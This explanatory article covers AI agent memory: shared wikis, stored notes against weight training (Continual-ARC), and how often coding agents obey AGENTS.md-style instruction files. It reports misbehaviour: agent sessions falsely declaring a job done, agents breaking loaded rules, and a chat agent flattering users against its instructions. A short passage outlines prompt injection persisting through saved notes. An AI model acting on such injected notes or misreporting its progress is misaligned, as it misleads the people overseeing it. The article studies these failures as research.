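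This improvement probably came partly from having one writer per page and partly from quoting instead of summarising, but the experiment does not separate the two effects. Claude also revised the instructions after seeing where it had failed on this task, so a perfect score on the same facts is weak evidence of how well the instructions would work for another acquisition.

An agent could ignore the written rule that each agent keeps to its own page, and overwrite another's work. Software can prevent this more reliably. If the store keeps a version number for each page, it can reject B's save when A has changed the page since B opened it. B then has to read A's entry before trying again. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems*, a vendor's summary of a talk by Anthropic staff, lists versioning, controls on simultaneous writing, and permissions among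 the features of Anthropic's newer memory system. Lorica also recommends treating shared memory as a shared database.

### The price of upkeep

Building a wiki takes computing power, which the saving of 20,000 tokens per question on the Stainless documents can offset only if people ask enough questions. If each of the 128 building sessions had used a million tokens (an invented figure), the wiki would have taken 128 million tokens to build, and people would have had to ask 6,400 questions to save that many. This calculation leaves out the value of better answers, but also the computing power needed to keep the pages current as the documents change.

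A wiki can also end up longer than its sources. For one LAB task, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki totalling 203 kilobytes, so an agent could have read the originals in less time.

Crowding is most serious in the preloaded text, which takes up part of the context window in every session, even when the task doesn't require it. Like an instruction file, this text works less well as it grows, and a false line in it misleads Claude in every session instead of only when Claude looks it up. Much of offline review therefore consists of keeping the preloaded text short by moving details to the notes or the wiki and leaving a link. But Claude then has to retrieve those details when it needs them, so developers have to balance crowding against dependence on retrieval.

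Some users have found memory notes and their offline review unnecessary for their work. In a July post in *Agentics*, theahura (2026), a developer whose company had built a product around searching old transcripts, reported that this search brought no benefit on software tasks as long as agents had other sources of context. Automatically going through transcripts to improve an agent's context also did little unless a person took part. The report is more credible because it went against the premise of the company's own product, and it is consistent with Fable 5's approach in Pokémon. A software project already contains its current code, so a note that repeats what the code does saves the agent very little work.

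## Continual-ARC, a test of stored notes against training

Anthropic's memory experiments compared agents that kept notes with agents that kept none. The experiments did not test whether training the model on the same experience would have taught it more, especially for tasks that no note covers. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) argues that storing notes should not count as learning, and that under certain conditions an agent that only stores notes needs far more examples than one trained on its experience.

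### The memo argument

Xu and colleagues compare stored notes to a diary. A lesson written in a diary helps only when the writer opens it to the right page, whereas a lesson the writer has absorbed is available everywhere. Likewise, without its notes, an agent with external memory is only as competent as it was on the day it was released.

They accept that the whole system may still improve, since a fixed model can apply a good rule in its context window to cases nobody has written down. Their claim is about what the model can do without the rule, and it follows directly from the weights being fixed. This limit may not matter to a developer whose agent always has its notes. It matters more in practice when an agent has to combine things it has learned separately, and they prove a theorem for this case.

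Suppose a domain has $k$ basic elements and the agent has to know the right result for any two of them together. There are $N = k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and the agent has stored the result for $n$ of them. For the other pairs it has to reason from its stored examples. The theorem assumes that the fixed model then gets at most a fraction $\bar\alpha$ of them right, whichever examples it retrieves. The agent's overall accuracy is at most

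$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha$$

so to reach a target accuracy $t$ above $\bar\alpha$, it has to store at least

$$n \ge \frac{t - \bar\alpha}{1 - \bar\alpha}\,N$$

examples. Take an office agent that handles 50 kinds of discount, any two of which can apply to the same invoice under a rule peculiar to the company. That makes 1,225 pairs. If the model gets 60% of new pairs right and the company wants 90% accuracy, the agent has to store at least 919 worked examples. With 100 kinds of discount, it has to store 3,713. (These numbers are invented.) A trained model might need far fewer, because the number it needs depends on how complex the combining rule is and not on how many pairs there are. This holds only if the training method is able to learn that kind of rule.

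The result depends heavily on $\bar\alpha$. If someone writes the combining rule itself into a note and the model then gets 95% of new pairs right, the agent has passed its target and the theorem no longer applies. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and agree that longer context windows and better prompts can raise $\bar\alpha$. They expect $\bar\alpha$ to stay low where the model saw little of the rule in training, as with a firm's own legal conventions or medical protocols issued after training.

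The paper includes no experiment that gave stored notes and training the same computing power, and the earlier comparisons it cites had mixed results. Retrieval did well at supplying facts, but one study found that an agent's reflections on its work helped more when trained into the weights than when kept in an external store. According to the paper, its view on performance would be refuted if a fixed model with notes consistently matched an updated model on new combinations, given the same experience and resources.

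### Puzzles that return

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores stored notes and training on the same scale. It uses ARC puzzles, a format that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another, for example by drawing diagonal lines from every coloured cell. The solver has to work out the rule from a few demonstrations and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no professional knowledge, so an agent gains little from what its model has already learned about law or programming.

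The agent works through 200 instances of 25 rules, eight for each rule. A rule comes up a few times in a short period, disappears, and returns after a gap of up to 141 instances. Every instance has a new grid, so the agent can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. Only what the system has stored carries over between instances, because each one starts a new conversation. The agent sees a label identifying the rule, so it does not have to recognise a returning rule from the grid.

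Information costs something. The agent pays 1 for each demonstration it requests and 1 for each wrong answer, up to eight of each, and learns only whether an answer was right. If it fails, it pays the full budget of 16 however little it asked for. With $w$ wrong answers and $d$ demonstrations, the charge $c$ and the percentage of the budget used $u$ are

$$c = \begin{cases} w + d & \text{if solved} \\ 16 & \text{if not} \end{cases} \qquad u = 100\,\frac{c}{16}$$

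The main score, $U$, is the average of $u$ over a set of instances, and lower is better. A solved instance with a charge of 4 uses 25% of its budget, and an unsolved one uses 100%. A set of just these two has $U = 62.5\%$ and a solve rate of 50%.

A low $U$ may only mean that the model is good at puzzles. To isolate learning, Lenton and colleagues also ran each system with its stored material wiped before every instance. Let $U_0$ be the budget this wiped version uses, and $U^*$ the budget of a perfect memory, which pays the wiped version's charge on the first visit to each rule and nothing afterwards. The share learned is

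$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^*}$$

The score is 0 if storage brought no benefit and 1 if the agent used none of its budget on returning puzzles. For example, if the wiped version uses 40% of the budget on every instance, an agent with perfect memory would use that much on only 25 of the 200 instances and none on the rest, for an average of 5%. An agent that averages 26% has learned (40 − 26) / (40 − 5) = 0.4 of what it could have.

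After the 200 instances, the system stops learning and takes two tests of 100 instances each. One measures memorisation, using four new grids for each of the 25 familiar rules. The other measures generalisation, using 100 puzzles with rules the agent has not met during the run. Both tests report how much less resource use the system needs than the wiped version, as a fraction of the wiped version's use, $S = (U_0 - U)/U_0$.

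### A rule for every puzzle, rarely shown

Most runs used a harness called prime-agent with one of two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B or the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. These were compared with two simple systems in which the model does not control how memory works. A demonstration cache keeps every demonstration the agent has requested and shows it again when the rule returns, without counting it as a new request. A program library prompts the model to write a Python program, stores the program if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it first the next time.

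The guidance in the table below told the agent in the harness to follow much the same procedure itself by writing a program for each rule, checking it, saving it and looking for it when the rule returned. The numbers are the shares saved on the two tests.

| What carries over | Qwen, familiar rules | Qwen, new rules | GLM, familiar rules | GLM, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration cache | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
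| Program library | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Harness as shipped | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Harness, asked to save liberally | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Harness with guidance | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | not tested | not tested |

The harness as shipped saved nothing measurable with Qwen. With GLM, it did better when Lenton and colleagues repeated the whole run, and its saving on familiar rules averaged 0.25 over three runs. That is about half of what the cache saved by replaying old demonstrations.

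GLM had written down what it needed. By the end it had saved 106 notes, including a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzles. But prime-agent showed it at most six notes at the start of an instance, and chose them before the puzzle appeared. GLM returned 154 times to a rule it had a note about, and the note was among those shown only 40 times (26%). It solved all 40 of those instances and used 10.6% of the budget. On the other 114 it used 23.7%, almost as much as the wiped version used on returning puzzles. The 40 were not a random sample, so something else may explain part of the difference. Still, most of the notes' value went unused because GLM was so rarely shown the right one. GLM could also have searched its notes, but it searched or read them on only 43 of the 154 returns.

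Three harnesses running on GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, also produced no measurable savings as shipped, each for a different reason. Prime-agent discards a note at the end of the session unless the agent marks it as global, and the agent never did so in 600 sessions. Hermes-agent loaded its saved files on nearly every return, but they mostly contained general advice on how to approach a puzzle. OpenClaw has a background process, similar to Anthropic's offline review, that moves a memory into the preloaded text only after the agent's own searches have found it several times. The agent seldom searched, so the process moved nothing.

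With Luna at its high reasoning setting, asking the agents to store more notes clearly helped only one of the three harnesses, prime-agent, which then saved 0.42 on familiar rules. OpenClaw wrote dozens of notes when asked, many of them named after a particular puzzle, but it read such a note on only one of the 329 returns in its logs. With the guidance, which also told the agent where to look, the three harnesses saved between 0.62 and 0.72.

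The harnesses and the stronger models could therefore memorise well once people had worked out what to store and where to find it. In Project Vend, developers likewise supplied a price-checking procedure that the agent had not found for itself. A better model might need less help, and a harness built for office work may perform better on office tasks than on coloured grids.

Qwen could not follow the guidance well enough to benefit from it. In another version, GLM wrote the programs and Qwen only had to use them. Over the last 50 instances, Qwen opened the program for the right puzzle 30 times. The program gave the correct grid in 27 of these cases, but Qwen solved only 17. This version saved 0.34 on familiar rules, and putting all 71 of GLM's files into Qwen's prompt raised the saving to 0.64. Much of the loss therefore came from Qwen not finding or opening the right file.

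### New rules

On new rules, none of the harness methods saved a measurable amount in the main comparison. The only exception that held up was GLM with the harness as shipped, which showed a small saving of 0.08 after many repeats of the test. A program that solves one puzzle does not solve another, so one would expect no saving from the program library. General advice could have helped, but it made very little difference.

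Training with DAgger, a method that uses a stronger model as a teacher, did better. Qwen plays, and each time it has to act, GLM writes the reply it would have given. GLM has read a page of advice on playing well that Qwen does not see. Training then makes Qwen more likely to reply as GLM did. The changes go into an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, and the original weights stay the same. The trained Qwen saved 0.57 on familiar rules and 0.29 on new ones. It solved about 50 of the 100 new puzzles, compared with 13 to 26 before training.

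Part of the gain came from learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen solved 18 of the new puzzles in prime-agent but 31 in a plain loop without tools, because in the harness it often failed to produce a reply the software could read. It used about 73% of the budget in the plain loop, while the trained model used 60%, a relative reduction of only about 17%. But the trained model also solved far more puzzles than untrained Qwen did in the plain loop or in the harness with GLM's page of advice, so it had evidently learned something about the puzzles too.

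The comparison is hard to interpret because training gave Qwen far more of the teacher's work than the notes did. Qwen trained on 21,047 replies from the teacher, GLM, which came to 21.3 million tokens, or 162 times what fits in Qwen's context window. Access to GLM alone does not explain the result, since notes from GLM brought no measurable saving on new rules, even when Qwen had every file in its prompt. The difference in quantity makes the comparison uneven, but it also reflects an advantage of training, because weights can take in far more material than a model can read at once.

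Notes might carry over better if they contained reusable parts. The rules of the familiar puzzles are all built from one library of 160 basic operations, such as shifting an object or filling cells, and many new puzzles need the same operations. Lenton and colleagues told GLM to keep small general functions and assemble its programs from them. It saved 75 functions but used only one in more than one program. When they gave it 131 functions from the actual library, GLM used them in fewer than one instance in ten and saved nothing.

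A library could not have saved GLM much, because an agent has to buy demonstrations to find out what a new rule is, and these made up most of GLM's charges on new puzzles. GLM with fixed weights solved about 94% of these puzzles, nearly twice as many as the trained Qwen. A developer free to choose either model would have done better to switch to GLM than to train Qwen.

The results therefore support the memo argument only for the weak model, Qwen. It did poorly on new combinations of familiar operations, and training helped but its notes did not. GLM could already work out most new rules from a few demonstrations, so $\bar\alpha$ was probably too high for the theorem to apply. Nobody trained GLM, so it is still unknown how much training would add to a strong model.

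Lenton and colleagues point out that most of their runs used fairly small models on the easiest of ARC's three editions. DAgger also requires a stronger teacher whose reasoning is visible, and the developer of the best available model has no such teacher. When they trained Qwen on wins and losses alone, it stopped improving after a few early wins. The successful training cost about $1,250 for 200 puzzles, excluding the cost of running the model. The first author's employer, Unify, builds agent systems, and the three harnesses that did badly come from other developers. The code and records are public, so those developers can check how their systems were run.

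Training a model on a fact does not guarantee that the model can use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models trained on bare statements of invented facts mostly learned to recite them. The models scored 27.4 points lower on using the facts than on reciting them. Training on varied restatements reduced the gap to 5.4 points.

### Prose and code as memory

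The notes that helped most in Continual-ARC contained a method the agent could run. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for methods over answers. The researchers gave seven models a computing problem, showed them either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and code, then tested them on the same problem with new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of 50 tasks with the explanation and code, and 6% with the answer alone. The gap was at least 32 percentage points for every model. Since the explanation and code always came together, the experiment does not show which helped more.

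Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) compared prose and code more directly in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. Each game has several levels, and what worked on one level may fail on the next. The agent kept Python scripts and text notes, while the harness logged every action and its result. The researchers tracked what the agent kept, changed and dropped at 689 level changes, across seven runs with three models.

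An earlier version of the agent kept its notes only in prose. It inferred from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, recorded this under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as settled from then on. Because the note was prose, the agent could not automatically check it against the recorded game. If the agent writes a rule as a script that predicts the result of each move, it can run the script on the log and see where the predictions fail.

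In the later runs, the agent only added to its text notes. In one game, it correctly wrote that the player occupied two cells, then wrongly corrected this to one, and went back to two 80 actions later. The mistaken correction stayed in the file, with nothing to mark it as withdrawn. The agent could resolve such contradictions by checking the complete log, but an agent without one would have to guess which note to believe.

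The scripts did not build up into a library either. The agent wrote 2,319 scripts before a change of level, and neither rewrote nor reused 74% of them afterwards. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of these calls went to a script from an earlier level. Most of the called scripts had details of the current level built in, such as the size of the board, so they failed on the next level. When the agent rewrote a script, it tended to keep the functions that described the rules of the game and replace those that described the layout. It lost little by dropping old scripts because it could work out their contents again from the log.

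The most serious errors came from values that were correct on one level and wrong on the next. In one game, the direction that brought two markers together reversed at each of two successive level changes. In all three of its runs, Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the first new level and had to correct it. In two runs, it then rewrote the script to take the direction as a parameter, a value supplied each time the script runs. At the next change, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, it only replaced the old value with the new one, and it made the same mistake at the next change.

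A text note telling the agent to check the direction on every level could have had the same effect, but in all three runs the agent just recorded each reversal as another fact. The script with a parameter had an advantage because it could not run until the agent supplied a direction. The office agent's note about the supplier directory has the same weakness as the fixed value. A script that required the directory's location would at least make the agent supply it each time.

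An agent that writes its memory as code does not always keep that code general. In one run with a Qwen model, a script for one level took the step size as a parameter, and the agent replaced it with fixed numbers on the next level. The Qwen runs cleared at most 42 of the 183 levels, while the Opus 5 runs cleared nearly all of them. Part of the apparent advantage of code therefore comes from the skill of the model that writes it.

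### Training a model to use its notes

Qwen's trouble with GLM's programs suggests that the two approaches could be combined by training a model to use its notes. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports an attempt to do this. Engram is a startup whose founders, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that training helps.

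Engram used three collections of material: about 100 million tokens of documents from an invented law firm, the data warehouse of an invented office-supplies business, and Engram's own internal workspace. Claude models wrote notes on each collection. A cheaper model, either Qwen 3.8 27B or GLM-5.3-Flash, then answered questions using the notes and the original material. Engram trained this model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate answers and a penalty for cost. Training changed only the model's weights, not the notes or the harness.

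Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points over the same model with the same notes but no training. The trained models also did better than leading commercial models that had the notes. Training cost between 5% and 30% as much as building the notes, and the trained models were cheaper to run than commercial models of similar accuracy.

This kind of training can improve both how the model chooses which notes to open and how it uses a note it has read, which better notes alone leave unchanged. In one of the company's examples, the agent is asked how a new engineer should set up a computer. The notes say that one guide has replaced another, and the agent has to recognise this and open the current guide for the details.

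Engram also tested whether training ties a model to one version of its notes. After edits totaling 23 million tokens, a model trained on the first version still beat an untrained one. Engram concludes that the model had learned general strategies for using notes. That is plausible, but the training and test questions came from the same three collections, so the model may also have learned facts about each collection that stayed true through the edits. Good results on an unfamiliar company's documents would be stronger evidence.

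### What people can inspect and undo

A developer can read the notes, delete bad ones, and test how the notes affect the agent. Running the agent with an empty store, as Lenton and colleagues did, shows how much of its behaviour depends on the notes. People outside the company that made the model can do this too. Wu and colleagues used their agent's files to trace what it believed, without access to the model's internals.

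When a model's weights change in use, it can drift from the tested version without a new release to prompt retesting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Chan points out in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many methods for evaluating AI systems and keeping their behaviour as intended assume a single, unchanging model.

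Developers can still keep some control over trained weights. Xu and colleagues call for a record of where each training example came from, saved versions of the model, and tests that block an update if it makes the model less capable or less secure. They would also put updates into separate adapters that people can switch off. Continual-ARC shows that part of this is practical. Its developers kept every adapter Qwen played with and can restore the model from any point in the run. But going back to an earlier adapter also removes everything useful the model has learned since.

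Readable notes do not always make an agent easy to supervise. Each of the Opus 5 runs in ARC-AGI-3 left more than 1.3 megabytes of notes, with withdrawn claims next to current ones. A supervisor could read them all and still not know which claim the agent would act on.

Notes are also easier to corrupt. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and if the agent saves them, they can affect later sessions without passing through any training step. If each contact with outside material independently has a probability $p$ of leaving such a note, and nobody filters or deletes anything, the chance of at least one after $n$ contacts is $1 - (1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 0.1%, that is about 63% after 1,000 contacts. Training gives developers a chance to screen the material, but a harmful example they miss can affect everyone who uses the model and is harder to remove.

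Sharing a model between users raises a similar problem. When one model was trained on two users' puzzles, its saving on new rules rose from 0.29 to 0.40, probably because it had more varied material to learn from. With real users, something the model learned from one customer could reach another. Developers can keep each customer's notes in a separate folder, but they cannot separate a shared set of weights by customer after training. Xu and colleagues would therefore keep raw, personal and short-lived information in external memory, and train only on lessons that have passed the checks.

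## AGENTS.md and written rules in coding projects

Many software developers keep lessons outside the model's weights, in an instruction file stored with their code. Codex and many other coding agents look for AGENTS.md, while Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public GitHub projects with such a file.

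### From a correction to a line in a file

Suppose a coding agent installs a Python package with pip, a common tool, but the project uses a newer one called uv. To make the correction last beyond the session, the developer adds "Install packages with uv, not pip" to the instruction file or asks the agent to add it.

The agent can also write the whole file. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each have a command that makes the agent explore the project and write a first draft.

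According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder at the start, and a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only when the agent works there. It skips AGENTS.md unless CLAUDE.md imports it.

*Agent READMEs* (2025) surveyed 2,303 instruction files. About two thirds describe the project's architecture, but only 14.5% cover security, according to a summary in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026). The files that Voria and colleagues collected from real projects had a median length of 638 words, and the longest had more than 16,000.

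Rule files grow because adding a rule takes seconds and removing one is risky. If an agent stops using pip after a developer adds a rule to use uv, the developer cannot tell whether the rule caused the change or whether a newer model would have chosen uv anyway. Deleting the rule might bring the mistake back, and keeping it seems harmless. *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), a small Japanese calligraphy business's account of its own AI agents, describes months of writing a new rule after each mistake.

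An invented instruction file might look like this after one month:

```
- Install packages with uv, not pip.
- Run the whole test suite before you finish.
- Do not edit files in migrations/.
```

After six months, it has grown:

```
- Install packages with uv, not pip.
- Run the whole test suite before you finish.
- Do not edit files in migrations/.
- Write dates as YYYY-MM-DD.
- Put new API routes in server/routes/.
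- Ask before adding a dependency.
- The whole test suite takes 25 minutes. Run only the
  tests for the files you changed.
- Update CHANGELOG.md after every change.
```

The two rules about tests now conflict on every task, so the agent breaks one whenever it follows the other. One developer wrote the first rule after a change to the billing code broke the invoice page. Another wrote the second after the agent had spent an afternoon running slow tests. A developer who notices the conflict may add a third rule, but it would be better to replace the first two with one, such as running the relevant tests while working and the whole suite once at the end.

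*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives real examples of such neglect, including a code-review tool whose header no longer stated the correct number of rules. It recommends maintaining instruction files as carefully as a program's configuration.

### Success with and without a file

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files help agents complete real programming tasks. They ran four combinations of agent and model on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects, none of which had an instruction file. For the other benchmark, CTXBench, they collected 138 tasks from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

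On both benchmarks, each agent worked once without a file and once with a file it had generated using its own recommended command. On CTXBench, it also worked with the developers' file. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark and file | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
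| SWE-bench Lite, generated | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 | 48.3 |
| CTXBench, no file | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 59.6 |
| CTXBench, generated | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 57.8 |
| CTXBench, human-written | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |

Neither human-written nor generated files made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. Human-written files did significantly better than generated ones, by about 4 percentage points. Their average gain of 2.4 points over no file could easily be due to chance, but 138 tasks are too few to rule out a real gain of that size.

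The added cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and human-written files raised it by about 19%. Agents also took two to four more steps per task on average, where a step is one action such as running a command or changing a file.

Agents largely followed the instructions in these files but did not solve significantly more tasks. They used uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. With a file, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the project.

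### Loading the file or looking things up

A smaller experiment from July also varied how the agent received the information. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared having no file, having the full file always in the context, and selective retrieval, where the agent got a short hint to look up pages on particular topics when it needed them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, with each task run three times per condition.

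Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no file and 55.6% in each of the other conditions. Codex passed 58.8% with no file, 56.9% with the file always loaded and 52.9% with selective retrieval. None of these differences was statistically significant. But an experiment this small would miss a true 30-percentage-point difference more than 40% of the time. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

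Another weakness of the selective retrieval test is that, for two of the three projects, it changed what information the agent received as well as how the agent received it. The pages for those projects came from automatically generated wikis about 10 and 18 times as long as the instruction files.

In both studies, instruction files brought no measurable gain in tasks solved. The studies are not fully independent, since both include tasks from the opshin compiler project. They differ on cost, with Khatri finding no general increase. Claude Code finished the opshin tasks about 24% faster when it had the project's information. The opshin file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran it 3.67 times per attempt with no file, 2.44 times with the file loaded and 1.67 times with selective retrieval.

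This saving comes from only a few tasks, and Khatri noticed it after the experiment, but it may explain why studies disagree about cost. Telling an agent to test thoroughly adds work, while warning it about slow tests can save work. In an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, summarised by Voria and colleagues, AGENTS.md files were associated with 28.6% shorter running times.

### Why following the file may not raise success

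Much of what these files contain is available elsewhere in the project. For three of the four models, nearly all generated files included an overview of the code, but agents did not find the relevant code any sooner with one. They can list folders and search for names themselves. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation and retested three of the agents, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than human-written ones. An instruction file may therefore help more in a project with little other documentation.

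Following a rule can also add work without improving the result. Extra tests, for example, help only if they reveal a mistake the agent can fix. When the researchers removed the testing section from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost per task fell by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success.

Other failures have causes that a general instruction file does not address. Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but its code retried after a login failed. Khatri judged that such failures came from a lack of programming skill rather than missing knowledge about the project. In 36 further runs on two of these tasks, neither way of supplying the information raised the pass rate. More specific advice might have helped, but the developer would have had to foresee the problem.

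A file can also change the agent's work in a way that the benchmark does not measure. In McMillan's experiment with Claude Code, the instruction file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". About two thirds of functions had the comment when the agent was given this instruction, compared with none of 1,669 without it. Following the rule had no detectable effect on how many of the project's tests the code passed.

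This supports the main reply to both studies, which is that instruction files often exist to record conventions and prohibitions, and tests of whether code works don't measure compliance with these. If an agent edits a file in the migrations folder of the invented project, all the tests may pass, but the developer still has to undo the edit. A rule against a rare but serious mistake could be worth having even if none of a few hundred benchmark tasks gives the agent a chance to make it.

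Gloaguen and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the project's documentation does not already contain. However, a convention helps only if the agent follows it reliably, and an agent using a named tool more often is only weak evidence that it does.

### Rules in the context that agents still break

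Including McMillan's marker was about as easy as following a rule can be, but the agent still left it out of roughly a third of functions. Compliance stayed between 60% and 68% whether the file had 25 or 500 lines and whether the rule was at the top, middle or end. It varied much more by task, from 45% when Claude Code reworked an existing sidebar to 84% when it built a button.

Compliance also tended to fall within a session. The odds that a function carried the marker fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote, although the decline was uneven and absent in one of the three longer tasks. McMillan found this pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it. It suggests that an agent with a rule in its context from the start may still fail to apply it later in the session.

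In some sessions, McMillan added a second file that forbade ordinary comments inside functions. The agent then added the marker 64.1% of the time, compared with 63.7% without the contradiction. The conflict did not reduce compliance with the original rule, but every function with the marker now broke the second one. With the invented file, the agent might similarly keep running the whole test suite without ever mentioning that another rule forbids it.

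McMillan's finding on length seems to contradict Anthropic's advice to keep instruction files under 200 lines, but McMillan measured compliance with only one rule while varying the text around it. Compliance may depend more on how many rules apply to the same piece of work. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models 10 to 160 rules for a single reply, such as words to include or avoid. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply that followed all of them, however Eliav formatted the list.

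A model can fail this test while following most of its rules. If it follows each of $n$ rules with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it follows all of them is

$$P(\text{all } n) = p^n$$

If a model follows each rule independently with probability $p = 0.95$, the chance that it follows all of them is about 60% for 10 rules but less than 2% for 80. The share of individual rules that models follow also falls as the list grows. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises a 2025 test in which the best of 20 models followed only 68% of 500 instructions to include particular words in a business report. Few instruction files have that many rules, and newer models may do better.

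*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks that were closer to ordinary programming work. Each task came with 25 to 35 rules in places such as project files, tool descriptions and the user's messages. The models passed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the checks. The researchers also ran tasks without the rules to see what the models would do anyway. Every model did 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points worse on rules that went against its habits.

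This matters for instruction files because corrections nearly always go against the agent's habits. A developer writes "use uv" because the agent used pip, so the overall scores probably overstate how well agents follow such lines. The percentages are uncertain because another model judged most of the checks, and replacing that judge changed many of the verdicts.

Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when instructions from different sources conflict. Across nine older models, project files had the same priority as the user's own instructions. A forgotten line in AGENTS.md could therefore override the user's current request, although the test used only four invented conflicts.

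In one study of real projects, agents followed most written rules either every time or never. Voria and colleagues linked 621 versions of instruction files to 6,541 code changes made by agents, and wrote small programs to check the changes against the rules. Of the 2,053 rules they could check, agents always followed 54.4%, never followed 37.3%, and followed the remaining 8.3% some of the time. The average compliance rate was 59.8%.

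Some of the rules in the "never" group may be misclassified. When the researchers inspected a sample of their checking programs, 29% did not test the rule correctly, often because they treated an example in the file as a requirement. A quarter of the rules also had just one relevant change, so their rate had to be 0% or 100%. But the split remained when the researchers kept only rules with at least five relevant changes. The split does not contradict the finding that agents use tools more when a file names them, since an agent can use uv far more often because of a rule and still break many of the file's other rules.

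Agents also seem to follow rules more reliably when compliance is easy to check. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared a guided-reflection chat agent's behaviour with its instructions. The agent used its scripted ending in 98% of sessions and kept to a two-sentence limit in 72% of its replies. Yet it praised or validated the user in about half of its turns, which its instructions prohibited. In a coding project, an agent would probably follow "keep functions under 40 lines" more reliably than "write simple code".

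### One firm's count of its own failures

The calligraphy business tried to find out how often a missing rule caused its agents' mistakes. The two-person firm has about a dozen specialised AI roles, which all run on Claude models and rely on shared documents as memory. It had AI models search about 4,000 recorded conversations and sort the roughly 1,900 failures that the people or the system had caught.

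In the firm's two samples, only 0.6% and 2.8% of failures involved a missing rule. In about 91% of failures, the relevant rule was fully loaded. Usually the agent seemed not to recognise that the rule applied. In about one case in eight, it recognised the rule and did something else. A second analysis supported the conclusion that missing knowledge was seldom the problem, but could not reliably separate those two kinds of failure.

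These figures are consistent with the rules being useful. The firm also replayed real failures with and without the relevant rule, and its strongest model repeated the mistake 9% of the time without the rule and 3% with it. Suppose 1,000 situations carry a risk of error and the firm has rules for 980 of them. At those rates, the agents would make about 29 mistakes where a rule exists and about 2 where none does. A loaded rule would be present in 94% of the failures, even though rules prevent two thirds of the mistakes they cover.

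The firm later published a correction to its claim that written reminders caught none of 19 cases in which agents redid work the firm had already settled. It had found those cases by searching for places where a person had corrected the agent. When a reminder works, the person has nothing to correct, so the count could only include reminders that had failed.

The low share of missing rules suggests that a firm with a long rulebook has little to gain from adding more. The calligraphy business now tries to count the causes of its failures before writing another rule, and it has moved some checks into software. It also deletes every copy of an outdated claim when it corrects one, because its agents once used an old version they were still loading even though three documents had the corrected fact.

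## Claude Code, its control code and the faults of spring 2026

The calligraphy firm's agents broke rules that they had in their context, so the firm moved some checks into software. A programming job that lasts several hours needs more such software. Orchestration code controls when each session starts, what the model reads first and who checks the work. This code can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, but a fault in it can make an unchanged model perform worse, as happened to Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

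### Handing work from one session to the next

Building a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, from a one-sentence request takes more than one context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes two ways Claude models failed at such jobs, even with compaction. Some sessions tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what the unfinished code was for. Later in a project, a new session would see that much of the website already worked and declare the job done.

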